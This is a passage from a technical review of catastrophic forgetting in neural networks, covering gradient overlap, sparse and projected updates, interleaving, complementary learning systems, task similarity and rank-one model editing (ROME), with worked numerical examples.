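Constant gradients are also a strong assumption. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) gives the conditions under which they stay nearly constant: very wide layers, suitable starting weights and a small learning rate. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, relied on the weaker assumption that the ranking of the overlaps stays roughly the same even if their sizes change.

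Ren examined this in a network that learned to recognize handwritten digits. After one deliberately large training step on an image of a 4, the network gave a higher probability to "4" when shown a 9, but its answer for a 0 hardly changed. Over 1,000 passes through the training data, the early passes were messy and the sizes of the overlaps changed considerably, but their ranking was fairly stable for most of the training. Some pairs of digits that don't look alike to people also overlapped strongly, such as 6 and 7, and 2 and 5. The similarity of gradients in that network therefore only partly matches what people would call similar.

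Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, extended the analysis to the fine-tuning of language models, which is further training after a model has learned from a large body of text. They hypothesize that overlap may explain some of the false statements that become more common after fine-tuning. Training a model on the answer to one question can also make it more likely to use phrases or facts from that answer in response to a different question. The model would then be producing a learned response where it doesn't belong, without having lost anything.

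*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) tests interference more directly. The experimenters asked language models a set of questions, trained them on the ones they got wrong, and checked whether they could still answer the others. They also measured the similarity between the error gradients of the old and new items. When it is negative, a small step that reduces the error on the new item increases the error on the old one. Among old items with negative similarity, the models mainly forgot those in the most negative third rather than those in the least negative third.

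The result fits the formula, but it does not establish the paper's conclusion that gradient conflict alone caused the forgetting. A weakly learned answer tends to have a steep error slope, which makes its gradient larger, but it would also be easier to lose in any case. Comparing old items that the model had learned equally well would be a better test.

When a language model trains on new text, it also gets no error signal that would raise the score of a token (a word or piece of a word) missing from that text. The model scores each possible next token using a row of weights in its final layer, called the token's output embedding. With the usual training error, the slope of the error with respect to that score is the token's predicted probability, minus 1 if the token is the correct next one. A token that never occurs in the new text is never correct, so its slope is always positive and training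 keeps pushing its score down.

In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) traced much of the forgetting they measured to the output embeddings of such absent tokens. Their models had 160 million to 12 billion parameters. In the seven settings where training was stable, a one-line change to the training procedure removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting, so the rest must have another source. Editing the affected embeddings after training recovered less than 5%, so by then the damage was probably not confined to those embeddings. Other weights may have adjusted to them as they drifted.

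### Where the first-order formula fails

The overlap formula is a first-order approximation, so it treats the effect of each weight as constant during a step. It can be wrong even for a network with one hidden unit. Suppose the output is the input times a weight $a$ times a weight $b$, and both weights are 1. Training on an input of 0.5 with a target of 2 and a learning rate of 1 raises both weights by 0.75. According to the formula, the output for an input of 1 should rise from 1 to 2.5, but it rises to 1.75 × 1.75, or 3.06. The difference of 0.56 is the product of the two weight changes. With a learning rate of 0.1, it would be a hundred times smaller.

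Ren argues on these grounds that the omitted part is negligible over a single small step, but accepts that it can matter over many. This restriction is a problem for a theory of forgetting, since forgetting usually takes many steps.

Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, measured how serious the restriction is. They fine-tuned language models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In one version, a model learned 320 associations between invented names and four possible labels, then 128 new ones. They tracked 64 of the old associations and recorded the margin for each, the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the most likely wrong answer. They counted an association as forgotten when its margin fell below zero.

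To build a first-order model, they recorded a training run, nudged the weights at some point in it, replayed the rest and measured how the margins changed. The model's predictions for new small nudges had correlations between 0.974 and 0.998 with the actual effects at the lowest learning rate. This shows that small weight changes had nearly proportional effects, though it does not quite test the overlap formula, because a nudge is not a training step on one item.

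Five predictions about forgetting that relied on this approximation nevertheless failed. In the smallest language model, Su and Zhang had checked it for weight changes of up to 0.08, but they estimated that a typical fact would be lost only after a change of about 1.4, some 18 times larger. Random variation alone moved the weights by about 0.77 in a run of 40 steps. Training therefore moved the weights beyond the range where the approximation was known to be accurate, whether or not the model forgot anything.

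The first-order model was more useful for identifying facts that were safe. For each fact, Su and Zhang compared the lowest margin in the recorded run with an estimate of how much the fact's sensitivity to nudges had changed during that run. The margin was larger than the estimate for 1,436 facts, and the language models forgot none of these in any repeat of the training. When the estimate was at least sixteen times the margin, they forgot 63% of the facts in at least one repeat. Su and Zhang noticed the pattern only after seeing some of the results. Their later runs agreed with it but contained too few failures to establish where failures occur.

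The calculations above assume plain gradient descent, in which each step follows the gradient. Adam, a widely used optimizer, rescales each weight's step according to that weight's recent gradients, so the overlap of the raw gradients no longer determines the effect on another item. In Su and Zhang's experiments, doubling a nudge roughly doubled its effect throughout a run of plain gradient descent, but only for about the first ten steps under Adam.

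Some networks can also lose an item suddenly while the weights change smoothly. A Hopfield network recalls a memory by letting its units influence one another until their activations settle into a stable state, called an attractor. Essex, Janson and colleagues (2025), in *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network*, followed the attractors of an 81-unit network while it learned sets of six random patterns. They found that memories appeared and disappeared at bifurcations, points where a tiny change in the weights creates or destroys an attractor.

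The network can settle into the old memory right up to a bifurcation, which eliminates that state. The slope of the output at the earlier weights does not measure this jump. Essex and colleagues saw the same kinds of bifurcation when the network lost a memory during training on one set of patterns and when it switched to another set, so sudden loss did not require a change of task. Their network differs from the 1989 networks in both its learning rule and its method of recall. A network that passes activity once from input to output has no settling process, so its abrupt losses need a different explanation, such as many small shifts that finally push the right answer below a rival.

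## What happens when items are made to share less

If overlap causes interference, a network whose items overlap less should forget less. It should also lose some of the benefits of overlap, mainly the ability to generalize from one item to similar ones. Testing remedies for catastrophic interference can therefore help show what causes it, even when the remedies have little practical use.

### Sparser patterns in the hidden layer

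French (1991) claimed in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* that catastrophic forgetting is a direct consequence of overlap in the hidden layer. To measure the overlap of two items, he took the smaller of their two activations for each hidden unit and averaged these values. For example, the patterns (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0, 1, 0.2) overlap by 0.3. This overlap differs from the inner product of gradients, but if activations lie between 0 and 1, the overlap is zero exactly when the hidden-to-output part of that inner product is zero.

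His remedy, activation sharpening, adds a correction to every training step. After the network has processed an input, the program finds the few most active hidden units and gives each a slightly higher target, $A + \alpha(1-A)$, where $A$ is the unit's activation. Every other hidden unit gets a slightly lower target, $A - \alpha A$. With $\alpha = 0.2$, one of the most active units at 0.6 gets the target 0.68, and a less active unit at 0.5 gets 0.4. Backpropagation treats the difference between each unit's activation and its target as an error and adjusts the weights into the hidden layer. The network then processes the input again and trains in the ordinary way.

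Over many steps, each item comes to depend on a few strongly active units. Training hardly changes the weights leading out of a nearly inactive unit, so a new item mainly disturbs old items that use the same active units.

French tested this in a network with eight input, eight hidden and eight output units. He trained it on eleven associations, then on a new one, and counted the training cycles the network needed to relearn one of the original eleven. He averaged the results over twenty runs, stopping any run that reached 500 cycles.

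| Hidden units sharpened | Cycles to relearn an old association |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary backpropagation) | 330 |
| 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 53 |
| 3 | 175 |
| 4 | 326 |
| 5 | 346 |

The measured overlap followed roughly the same curve. Two units plausibly did better than one because a single active unit out of eight allows only eight distinct patterns, too few for eleven associations, while two allow 28. French tentatively suggested sharpening the smallest number of units that gives every item its own pattern.

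Sharpening improved savings, meaning how quickly the network relearned the old association, but not immediate recall. The network did very badly when first tested on that association, apparently with or without sharpening. Sharpening seems to have preserved more of what the network needed to recover the answer.

French predicted that sharpening would make networks generalise less well, because fewer units contribute to each answer, but he did not measure this. At the workshop summarised in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, Stephan Lewandowsky reported that sharpening reduced interference without harming generalisation. Generalisation did suffer in models that removed overlap by making each hidden unit respond to a separate range of inputs, so the effect on generalisation depends on how a method reduces overlap. French reported at the same workshop that sharpening was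 ineffective for large data sets, because there were too few distinct localised patterns to represent all the items.

### Choosing which memory slots to change

A very large store can give a language model far more distinct patterns. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) used a model with 1.3 billion parameters and replaced part of one ordinary layer with a memory layer of a million slots. Each slot had a key, which determined when the model used it, and a value, which contributed to the output. For each token the model retrieved 32 slots in each of four parallel lookups, so most slots went unused in any given answer.

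Sparse use alone did not prevent forgetting. When Lin and colleagues trained every slot that the new text used, the model still forgot catastrophically, perhaps because some slots serve general purposes such as predicting syntax. They therefore scored each slot $i$ by how specific it was to the new text:

$\text{score}(i) = \dfrac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log\dfrac{B+1}{b(i)+1}$

Here $c(i)$ is the number of times the current batch of text uses the slot, $B$ is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text (1,000 in this case), and $b(i)$ is the number of those batches that use the slot at least once. A slot that every batch in the sample uses scores zero, however often the current batch uses it. Training then changes only the values of the highest-scoring slots.

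Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, changing 500 slots at each step, and tested it on an unrelated set of questions, NaturalQuestions. Its score on that set fell by 11%. Fine-tuning all the weights reduced the score by 89%, and LoRA reduced it by 71%, but the model learned the new facts no better with either method.

Lin and colleagues also tried choosing the same number of slots by how often the new text used them, ignoring how often ordinary text did. The model learned about as much but forgot more. Both versions changed the same number of slots, so the difference probably came from which slots they changed rather than how many, as the overlap account predicts. The comparison with full fine-tuning is less controlled, because the memory model started with a higher score and used a different optimizer in the main experiment. The memory model still forgot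 less when all the methods used the same optimizer.

Memory layers can be added to an existing model. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) added them to Qwen-2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, and selected slots by measuring how surprising the new tokens were against a background of other text. They report that the model learned new facts with minimal forgetting.

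Li (2026), in *Associative Memory for Non-Stationary Environments*, separated the items more completely. Once the system commits a memory, later training cannot alter it, and the system creates a new memory only when an input is sufficiently unlike the existing ones. The threshold for creating a memory is higher than the threshold for leaving the current one, which stops noise from producing many duplicates. On synthetic data the system retained old memories and grew to the size the data required, but it recalled individual items no more accurately than strong alternatives did. It also had to classify each input as a new item or a distorted old one, which a network with superposed storage never does explicitly. A misclassification would either split one memory in two or merge two that should be separate.

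### Steering changes away from old items

Items can keep sharing weights if each change avoids the directions in weight space that affect the old items. Gradient projection does this by removing, before each training step, any part of the new item's gradient that lies along the gradients of protected items, so that the remainder has zero overlap with all of them. *Understanding Catastrophic Interference* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) lists gradient projection among five main families of remedy.

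In the two-weight memory, an ordinary correction for item 2 moved the weights from (1, 0) to (0.04, −1.28), which changed item 1's output from 1 to 0.04. Projection first removes the part of item 2's input, (0.6, 0.8), that lies along item 1's input, (1, 0), leaving (0, 0.8). A step of −2 along (0, 1), which has the same direction, then moves the weights to (1, −2). This corrects item 2 completely and keeps item 1's output at 1.

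The protected step is longer than the ordinary one, 2 instead of 1.6, and this extra movement affects any item the program is not protecting. The output for an item with input (0, 1) would move by −2 instead of −1.28. The step gets longer as the protected item and the new one become more similar. If their inner product were 0.99, the step would have to be about 14 units long, because so little of the new input would remain after projection.

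Projection also uses up the directions in which the weights can change. A memory with two weights has none left once it protects two items whose inputs point in different directions. Projection also blocks helpful changes along with harmful ones, so a protected item gets no transfer from learning other items. If the weights are (0, 0) and both items have the target 1, an ordinary step on item 2 raises item 1's output from 0 to 0.6, whereas a projected step leaves it at 0.

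In a network with hidden units, the protected directions change as the weights change, so the protection is only approximate, though it can still work well. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) compares ordinary fine-tuning, plain LoRA and a method that protects the directions relevant to the first task. The protective method greatly reduced forgetting where it was otherwise worst, and the network learned the second task about as well as with the other methods. Plain LoRA confines each update to a small number of directions but does not choose them to avoid the old task. In a deep network, the share of LoRA's update that fell on the channels most important for the first task stayed at chance level, however few directions the update had. That may be why LoRA gave so little protection in Lin and colleagues' experiment. Some methods of editing single facts in language models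 also use projection.

Elastic weight consolidation is a softer version of the same idea. As Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) describe it in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, it adds a penalty to the new task's error:

$\dfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_i^*)^2$

Here $w_i^*$ is the value of a weight after the first task, $F_i$ estimates how much the old answers depend on that weight, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty treats each weight separately, so it applies even when changes to different weights cancel out. For an item with input (1, 1), raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the output unchanged, but both changes add to the penalty.

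A full version of the penalty also accounts for how pairs of weights act together. Hiratani (2024) found in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning* that, in a linear model, this version improved retention at every level of task similarity without reducing transfer, while the weight-by-weight version was much less robust. The direction of a change therefore matters more than the importance of the individual weights it alters.

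### Mixing old items with new ones

None of these methods requires training on the old items again. Interleaving instead mixes old items with new ones during training, which protects the old items without reserving any weights or directions. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, demonstrated interleaving in a network built by David Rumelhart that answers questions about plants and animals. Given a concept and a relation, such as "robin" and "can", the network should activate every correct completion, in this case "grow", "move" and "fly".

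The network was trained with 500 passes through the whole set of facts. Its patterns for plants separated from those for animals first, and later trees separated from flowers and birds from fish. Similar concepts developed similar patterns because they required similar answers. The inputs gave no information about which concepts were alike, since each concept had its own input unit. Because of this overlap, when the network then learned that a sparrow is a bird, with this fact mixed into the rest of the training set, it correctly gave sparrows the properties that robins and canaries have in common.

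A penguin is a bird that can swim but cannot fly. McClelland and colleagues taught the trained network about penguins in two ways, with the same learning rate. In focused learning, they presented only the penguin facts, over and over. In interleaved learning, they added the penguin facts to the full training set.

The network learned the penguin facts much faster with focused learning, but it began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as things that swim and do not fly. Its answers for the other birds became much worse. Its answers for fish improved slightly, because fish can do everything that a penguin can. The same weight changes therefore produced interference in some items and transfer in others. With interleaved learning, the network learned less from each presentation of the penguin facts, and the presentations were further apart, but it still learned the facts eventually,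 with hardly any interference.

The likely reason is that the penguin's pattern starts out close to the other birds' patterns, so the quickest way to reduce the penguin's error is to change weights that every bird uses. When the network trains on the robin again, the robin's error reverses that part of the change and leaves the part that distinguishes penguins from robins.

In the two-weight memory, alternating between the items brings the weights ever closer to (1, −2), the point that projection reached in one step. In any linear memory that starts with its old items right and has room for the new one, interleaving all the items leads to the same weights as projecting away from the old ones. Interleaving finds the safe direction by trial and correction, so nobody has to calculate it. Like projection, it doesn't protect old items that are left out.

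The items in this example still share the same weight, and their overlap is still 0.6. French's claim that overlap causes catastrophic forgetting therefore needs to be qualified. Overlap makes items vulnerable, but the damage also depends on whether training takes all of them into account. Reducing overlap works because it makes taking every item into account less necessary.

Rehearsal and weight penalties seem to preserve the same part of a deep network, the layers nearest the output. Ramasesh and colleagues trained image classifiers on five kinds of image and then on five others. Resetting the layers nearest the output to their earlier values restored much of the lost accuracy, while resetting those nearest the input helped less. Elastic weight consolidation and the replay of stored examples both worked mainly by limiting change in the layers nearest the output.

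### Fast and slow learning in the brain

Interleaving is slow, but people can remember an event after a single experience. McClelland and colleagues argued that the brain can learn both slowly and quickly because it has two learning systems. The hippocampus quickly stores new experiences in sparse patterns that overlap little. It then repeatedly reactivates them in the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, which learns a little each time. This mixes recent experiences with others, so the neocortex can gradually learn what they have in common.

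The effects of damage to the hippocampal system fit this account. A patient known as HM lost large parts of this system on both sides in an operation. He then had great difficulty learning new facts and remembering events from shortly before the operation, but his older memories seemed to be spared. In two experiments, by Winocur (1990) and by Kim and Fanselow (1992), rats operated on within a day of learning performed at chance, while those operated on later did much better. In other recordings from rats, hippocampal cells that were active together during exploration tended to be active together in later sleep. These findings support a gradual transfer between two systems. They are weaker evidence that the brain has two systems in order to avoid interference, a claim that rests mainly on how artificial networks behave.

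French (1997), in *Pseudo-recurrent connectionist networks*, pointed out that even if new information reaches the neocortex very gradually, it can destroy old information unless old patterns are mixed in. He also noted that the original experiences are often no longer available. For example, he vividly remembered his grandfather's kitchen table after twenty years without seeing it.

French's solution was a network with two parts, one for long-term storage and one for new learning. The program feeds random inputs to the storage part and records its outputs. These input–output pairs, called pseudopatterns, are rough samples of what that part has learned. The other part trains on them together with the new item, and the program then copies the trained weights into the storage part. In French's experiments, this network forgot gradually where an ordinary one forgot catastrophically, even without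 further training on the original items. Rehearsal can therefore work without accurate copies of the old items, as long as it roughly preserves the network's behaviour on them.

### Training on related material first

The networks of 1989 started from random weights, whereas a person who learns a list of words already knows the language. In 1993 Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington argued that this difference mattered. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* describes how Hetherington trained networks first on a large body of items of the same type as those in the lists, then on the lists, one after another. The prior training virtually eliminated the interference, as measured by savings.

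His explanation was that prior knowledge constrained how the network represented new items, so their hidden patterns overlapped less than they would in an untrained network. Pretraining therefore involves some separation as well as coordination. The items still share weights, but the network has learned to tell such items apart before the sequence begins.

Davidson and Mozer, in *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, studied how protection from interference builds up over a longer sequence of tasks. They taught an image network ten related tasks, such as answering whether a picture contains a red object. Each time they introduced a task, they drew half of the training examples from it and half from the earlier tasks, and they trained the network until it was 95% accurate on every task so far. The second task interfered strongly with the first, but interference decreased as the sequence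 went on.

Davidson and Mozer also copied the network at each stage and trained the copy on the next task alone. Copies made at later stages forgot less of the first task, but the network had practised that task more by then, which could explain the difference. A second comparison avoids this problem by measuring how fast the network forgot each task right after its first round of training on it. Apart from the first two tasks, those introduced later were forgotten more slowly. Experience with the earlier tasks must have helped, perhaps by giving the network features that suited the whole family, so that each new task required smaller changes. Experiments with only two tasks may therefore exaggerate how much a network would forget over a long series of tasks.

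Size seems to give little protection against forgetting when a network has not been pretrained. Ramasesh and colleagues varied the width of image networks that had no pretraining, changing the number of weights by a factor of about ten. Wider networks performed better on each task, but they lost nearly the same percentage of their accuracy on the first task as narrower ones did.

Large language models still forget despite their size and extensive prior training. The 89% fall in Lin and colleagues' experiment occurred within a thousand training steps, in a pretrained model with 1.3 billion parameters. Han, Song and Park also measured substantial forgetting in pretrained models with up to 12 billion parameters.

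These results don't directly contradict Hetherington's. Lin and colleagues filled each batch with rewordings of a single fact, an extreme form of blocked training, and measured the immediate score instead of savings. They also tested whether the model kept its pretraining knowledge, whereas Hetherington tested whether pretraining protected what the network learned afterwards. These experiments show that pretraining doesn't make a model immune to interference, but they don't measure how much protection it gives, because none of them varied the amount of pretraining while keeping the model and the later training the same.

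### How similarity affects interference and transfer

Reducing overlap is not always desirable, because overlap also produces transfer, where learning one item helps with another. Whether overlap helps or harms depends partly on how similar the old and new items are, though not in a simple way.

The two-weight memory can illustrate this if the similarity of its inputs varies while their length stays at 1. The weights again start at (1, 0), where item 1 is correct, and one training step then corrects item 2 completely. The table gives item 1's output after that step, for which the correct value is still 1.

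| Inner product of the two inputs | Item 1's output if item 2's target is 1 | Item 1's output if item 2's target is −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.19 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 1.19 | −0.31 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |

When both items have the target 1, interference is greatest at intermediate similarity. As the inputs become more similar, their overlap grows, but the correction for item 2 shrinks because the memory's output for it is already closer to the target. At either extreme of similarity, the overlap or the correction is zero, so item 1's output doesn't change. When the targets are opposite, the correction grows with the overlap, so interference increases steadily with similarity.

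Ramasesh and colleagues found the first pattern in image classifiers. They trained a network to distinguish two kinds of image, with a third category for everything else. They then made a range of second tasks by blending the images and labels of the first task with those of a dissimilar one. The network forgot the first task most when the blend was intermediate.

This helped them explain two earlier results that seemed to conflict. When a network had first learned to tell two objects apart, training on another pair of objects caused less forgetting than training on two animals. But when it had first learned two objects and two animals together, training on further objects caused more forgetting of the old object classes than of the animal classes. Ramasesh and colleagues suggested that the four-way task had led the network to represent animals and objects differently, and the two-way task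 had not. The similarity that matters is therefore between the network's representations, which depend on its previous training as well as on the images.

Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, found the same peak in a mathematical model. A small "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of one fixed "teacher" network and then another, using separate output weights for each. Each teacher has one hidden unit, so the student's two are enough to learn both. The student forgot most when the teachers' input weights were moderately similar. Lee and colleagues offer a different explanation from the one in the table. It may be easier for the student to devote a hidden unit to each teacher when the two are unrelated, whereas partly similar teachers are harder to separate.

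Lee and colleagues also varied two kinds of similarity independently in wider networks. Tasks can use similar features of the input, or they can combine their features into an answer in similar ways. Sorting handwritten digits into odd and even, and sorting them into low and high, could use the same features but must combine them differently. For a given total similarity, forgetting was worst when the two kinds were about equal. In Hiratani's linear model, the worst combination for both retention and transfer was similar features with dissimilar ways of combining them, which corresponds to the right-hand column of the table. McCloskey and Cohen's two lists, which had identical syllables, were an extreme case of this combination. Lee and colleagues used separate output weights for each task, so training on the second task could not overwrite the first task's output weights. This may partly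 explain why their result differs from Hiratani's.

Other recent work finds no peak, or finds one only under some conditions. In *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026), a network learned six tasks in a row, and it forgot more of the first task when the last task shared fewer classes with the first. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* derives a peak in forgetting at intermediate similarity in one regime of learning, but in another, forgetting falls steadily as similarity increases. In reinforcement learning, *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports no statistically significant effect of similarity by itself, and suggests that its effect depends on how complex the tasks are. An intermediate peak is therefore common, but it isn't a general law. The calculation above gives a reason to expect one when similar inputs require similar answers.

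New training improves an old item only if it moves the item's output towards its target. An item the network has already mastered can only stay the same or get worse, so experiments that begin with perfect performance find interference and never transfer to old items. The new task can still benefit from the old one. In Lee and colleagues' model, students initially learned the second task faster if it resembled the first task, but this advantage later reversed. Only students whose two tasks were nearly unrelated mastered the second one, while the others got stuck at a level of error that the same network would have got past if it had started from random weights.

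## Editing one fact in a language model

Facts in a trained language model go out of date, and retraining a large model to correct one of them is expensive. Model editing instead changes selected weights, and is meant to replace one fact without altering the others. The best-known editing methods treat part of the model as a linear memory, like the two-weight memory but with millions of weights. Within that part, we can calculate exactly how much an edit changes every other output.

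### Keys and values

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token of its input as a vector (a list of numbers) and updates these vectors in layer after layer. Attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and feed-forward layers work on each token's vector separately. Leaving out constant terms, a feed-forward layer turns an input $x$ into

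$W\,\sigma(Ux)$

The weights $U$ and a function $\sigma$, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero, produce the activations of the layer's hidden units. The weights $W$ turn those activations into the output.

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) describes each hidden unit as one entry in a memory. The unit's incoming weights are its key, which determines the pattern that activates it. Its outgoing weights are its value, which the layer adds to its output in proportion to the unit's activation.

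To test this, they sampled 160 units from a 16-layer model and collected the 25 pieces of text that activated each unit most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every unit, such as texts about television shows or texts ending in "substitutes". The evidence about values was weaker. In the upper layers, the token a unit's value favoured most matched the next token of its top text up to 3.5% of the time, far above chance (0.0004%), but most units showed no match.

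The same experiments are evidence against treating each unit as a separate record. A typical text activated hundreds of the 4,096 units in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every unit in it.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, therefore used a different interpretation, which the rest of this section follows. The key $k$ is the whole pattern of hidden activations, and the value is the output $Wk$. When the model processes "the Space Needle", the key represents the subject, and the value encodes the information the model retrieves about it, such as its location in Seattle. Each hidden unit contributes to many keys, so the facts are stored in superposition, sharing the weights in $W$.

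### Evidence that facts pass through these layers

Meng and colleagues supported their reading with causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 factual statements, then added noise to the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They repeated the noisy run while restoring the original vector at one token and one layer. Restoring it at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the feed-forward contribution there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

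Causal tracing shows which activations matter for recall, but not which weights store the fact. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle feed-forward layers could store a given fact equally well. Whether tracing finds the best layer to edit is a separate question.

Garcia, Liu and colleagues proved in *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) that any feed-forward layer is identical to a linear memory built from example inputs and their outputs, once the layer's hidden activations are suitably rescaled. The proof works for any sufficiently varied set of examples, so it doesn't show that the layer stores facts in particular. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) did show that slightly modified transformers can retrieve facts from feed-forward layers built to store them, with over 99% accuracy.

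Transformers can also store facts in the vectors that represent their subjects. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. When training could change the subjects' vectors, those vectors came to contain the facts, and the feed-forward layer learned only to select the requested fact. Ravfogel and colleagues confirmed this by freezing the layer and writing new, invented facts into the subjects' vectors. The layer retrieved many of the new facts without retraining, so it could not have been a store of the old ones.

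The evidence about ordinary language models is only correlational. A simple linear map could often recover a subject's attributes from its vector, most accurately in the middle and later layers. This is compatible with the memory interpretation, because the earlier feed-forward layers may have added the attributes to the vector.

### The rank-one edit

Meng and colleagues' editor is called ROME, for Rank-One Model Editing. It changes the matrix $W$ in one middle layer, in three steps.

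The edit starts by computing a key $k_*$ for the subject. The program puts short random texts in front of the subject's name, runs the model on each, and averages the hidden activations at the name's last token. Next it searches for a value $v_*$, an output vector that makes the model give the new answer. The search also favors values that keep the model's continuations of a prompt such as "Pierre Curie is a" close to what they were. Finally, the program changes the weights so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$.

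Many weight changes would achieve that, and ROME chooses the one that least disturbs the layer's outputs for ordinary text. Let the columns of $K$ be keys from a large sample of Wikipedia text, and let $C = KK^\top$. Meng and colleagues call $C$ the covariance of the keys, though they do not subtract the average first. Write $\Delta$ for the weight change and $r = v_* - Wk_*$ for the correction to the layer's output for the edited key $k_*$. ROME minimizes $\|\Delta K\|^2$, the total squared change in the outputs over the sample, subject to $\Delta k_* = r$.

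At the minimum, the method of Lagrange multipliers gives $\Delta C = \lambda k_*^\top$ for some vector $\lambda$, and so $\Delta = \lambda k_*^\top C^{-1}$. Applying this to $k_*$ and using the requirement gives $\lambda = r/(k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*)$. The edit is therefore

$\Delta = \dfrac{r\,k_*^\top C^{-1}}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$

A matrix formed from one column and one row like this has rank one, hence the method's name. The output for any other key $k$ changes by

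$\Delta k = r\cdot\dfrac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$

The fraction equals 1 for the edited key. If it is 0.3 for another subject, that subject receives 30% of the correction. When $C$ is the identity matrix and the edited key has length 1, the fraction is the inner product of the two keys, as in the two-weight memory.

Unlike the overlap formula for a whole network, this one is exact for the edited layer, however large the edit, because ROME doesn't change the weights that produce the keys. The model's final answer is harder to predict because the layer's changed output then passes through the later layers.

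### A worked example

The earlier two-weight memory has weights (1, 0), with input (1, 0) for item 1 and (0.6, 0.8) for item 2. Changing item 2's output from 0.6 to −1 requires a correction of −1.6. If the sample of ordinary text contains the key (1, 0) nine times and the key (0, 1) once, then $C$ is diagonal with entries 9 and 1, and $C^{-1}$ is diagonal with entries 1/9 and 1.

For the edited key, $k_*^\top C^{-1}k_* = 0.36/9 + 0.64 = 0.68$. For item 1, $k_*^\top C^{-1}k = 0.6/9 \approx 0.067$. The fraction is 0.067/0.68 ≈ 0.098, so item 1's output changes by −1.6 × 0.098 ≈ −0.16, falling from 1 to 0.84. The ordinary correction reduced it to 0.04.

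The table compares three edits that all give item 2 the output −1. The projection method, in the bottom row, leaves item 1's output unchanged.

| Edit | New weights | Output for (1, 0), previously 1 | Output for (0, 1), previously 0 | Total squared change over the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary correction ($C$ = identity) | (0.04, −1.28) | 0.04 | −1.28 | 9.9 |
| ROME | (0.84, −1.88) | 0.84 | −1.88 | 3.8 |
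| Projection away from (1, 0) | (1, −2) | 1 | −2 | 4.0 |

ROME minimizes the total disturbance by changing the rare key's output more than the common key's. An edit can therefore barely harm typical text and still badly damage a fact whose key points in an unusual direction.

The total squared change equals $\|r\|^2/(k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*)$, so some edits are necessarily more disruptive than others. If the edited key were (1, 0), the same correction of −1.6 would produce a total of 23, because so much of the sample uses that key. No choice of weights for this layer could make that correction with a smaller total.

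### Spillover from a single edit

Spillover is a change in an answer that the edit gives no reason to change. An early test, zsRE, checked for it with one unrelated question per edit, which was a poor way to detect damage. GPT-2 XL answered 24.2% of the unrelated questions correctly before editing, and its score stayed within about a point of that after an edit by any of seven methods.

Meng and colleagues therefore built a harder test, CounterFact, with 21,919 false statements to insert. The test also includes prompts about each statement's neighbours, which are other subjects for which the old answer is true. If an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, for instance, the neighbours would be other things in Seattle. The table gives results for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on 2,000 of these edits. Each score is the percentage of prompts for which the desired answer was more probable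 than the competing answer.

| Editor | New answer preferred | New answer preferred when reworded | Old answer preferred for neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| MEND (a trained network that predicts the edit) | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

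Unrestricted fine-tuning spread the new answer to nearly all the neighbours. Limiting the weight changes prevented this but made recall of the new fact depend on its exact wording. ROME avoided both problems, though its score on the neighbours fell by about four points. In one example on GPT-2 XL, the experimenters changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. After the edit with MEND, the model also described the physicist Robert Millikan as a medical scientist, while the edit with ROME left his field unchanged.

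Later tests found much more spillover. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, made single edits to GPT-J and checked nearby facts that should not have changed, such as a person's nationality after an edit to their team. They counted a fact as lost if the model got it right before the edit and wrong afterwards. Edits with ROME lost 65.9% of these facts, and the average over five editing methods was 64.7%.

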